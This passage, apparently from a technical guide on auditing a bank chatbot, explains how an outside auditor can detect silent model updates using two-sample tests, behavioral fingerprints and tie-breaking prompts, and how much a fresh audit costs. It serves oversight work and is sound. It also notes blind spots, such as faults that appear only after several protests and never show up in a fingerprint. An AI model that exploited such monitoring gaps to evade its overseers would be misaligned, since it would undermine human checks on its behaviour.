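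Response frequencies measured on the old version can't replace measurements of the new one. Suppose the old bank bot refused all 10,000 requests made after two protests, and the new version discloses details in 3 of 149. Pooling the results gives a disclosure rate of 0.03%, but the new version's rate is 2%. An auditor who has reason to believe the update changed little could give the old results some weight, but the certificate would then have to state that belief as an assumption.

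The safety monitor can stay the same, because it depends only on the bank's rule. The mapper needs to be checked again, because the new version of the chatbot may phrase its refusals differently.

### Noticing an unannounced change

Bainczyk's dissertation describes a framework for web applications in which each code change triggers testing, learning and verification. A bank could do this for its own chatbot, but an outside auditor doesn't see the code and has to infer any change from the replies.

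One way to detect a change in the chatbot is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution. The auditor collects the first set during the audit and the second later, using the same prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens match. If replies from different sets are less alike than replies from the same set, the chatbot has probably changed. To find out how large a difference chance could produce, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the sets many times and repeat the calculation.

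With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test had a median probability of 77.4% of detecting changes such as reduced numerical precision or a hidden watermark, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024, at less than a dollar per audit. Using a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, they found that 11 differed from the models Meta had published.

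If such a test is repeated every hour, a 5% false-alarm rate produces more than one false alarm a day on average. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) statistically combine the evidence over time. Their tool, Stability Monitor, takes a "fingerprint" of a model by sending it 800 short requests, then compares that fingerprint with an earlier one. In controlled trials, it detected changes in model family, model version, inference program and numerical precision at the next fingerprint. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect. The tool raised one alarm per change, but a handful of trials is too few to establish an error rate.

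Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method, which uses prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, the model sometimes picks one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to its weights can break the tie. With five such prompts and three replies to each, the measured difference was larger for a changed model than for an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

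But three replies are a small sample. If two tokens are exactly tied, all three replies will be the same 25% of the time even when nothing has changed. In a 23-day field study of 53 commercial endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, and found eight. The provider's public log confirmed one of them, in which requests for one Mistral model had started going to another.

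These methods are designed for developer interfaces. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) use ordinary conversations, which an auditor can also hold through a chat window. They trained a classifier to decide whether two conversations came from the same agent, and tested it on agents that shared a language model but had different hidden instructions. It ranked a matching pair above a non-matching one 77% of the time, and 94% of the time when it had 50 conversations from each agent.

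At the settings White and colleagues report, the detection rate was 36.7% with a false-positive rate of 9.5% for one pair, and 76.1% with 7.3% for 50 conversations. Their task is to recognise the same agent, so a "positive" is presumably a match. If so, an auditor using 50 conversations to look for changes would miss about 7% of changed agents and get a false alarm for about 24% of unchanged ones. Small edits are probably harder to detect than the differences in this test, where hidden instructions gave the agents clearly different roles and styles.

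Gao and colleagues' test had a ranking accuracy of only 60% on this task. White and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because the test had only one pair of conversations instead of repeated replies to many fixed prompts.

### Changes that a fingerprint misses

After an alarm, the auditor can no longer assume that the old results apply, although the chatbot has not necessarily become less safe. For example, when Stability Monitor flagged a model from the provider Parasail, the company confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a failure.

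The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence. Suppose an update changes only what the bank bot does after two protests. A fingerprint made of single messages never reaches that state, so the replies have the same distribution before and after the update, and collecting more of them won't reveal the change.

Ordinary conversations aren't much better. With the customers described earlier, *ppa* makes up 0.5% of conversations, so a sample of 50 has only a 22% chance of including it. If the new fault causes a disclosure in 2% of those requests, the chance of seeing a disclosure in the sample is about 0.5%.

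Some changes show up in unexpected places. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code and detected the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles. An auditor therefore can't assume that an update to a language model affects only the intended topic. But a new filter or tool can have a much narrower effect, and may leave every reply in the fingerprint unchanged.

The auditor can improve the fingerprint by adding conversations that lead to the states in the learned model. For a model with 40 transitions, visiting each one ten times takes 400 sessions, or about three hours at the earlier rate of 135 an hour. If one transition now breaks the rule half the time, the chance of seeing a violation is 99.9%. If it breaks the rule only 2% of the time, the chance falls to 18%, so this routine check can't replace a new audit.

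### What a new audit costs

After an update, the auditor can test each of the 40 transitions 149 times, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs 2% of the time. This takes

40 × 149 = 5,960 sessions,

or about 44 hours, if each session tests one transition and every attempt reaches the right state. If ten of the transitions require five particular replies first, and so take about 1,900 attempts each as in the earlier example, the total rises to about 23,600 sessions, or a week. A bank that updates its bot every few days would release the next version before the audit was finished.

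The auditor should therefore take a fingerprint before, during and after the audit. If the chatbot changes halfway through, the sessions from before and after the change come from different versions, and both groups may be too small to support the intended claim.

If 149 visits to each of the 40 transitions produce no violations, the auditor can report with 95% confidence, for any single transition, that it breaks the rule less than 2% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching every transition that reaches the 2% rate, the auditor would need 331 visits to each, or 13,240 sessions in total.

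The report should give the test dates, the version number if the bank provides one, the wordings, and the fingerprint results. It may describe the list of transitions as taken from the old model, but not as complete for the new version, because the update could have added a state that none of the 5,960 sessions reached.
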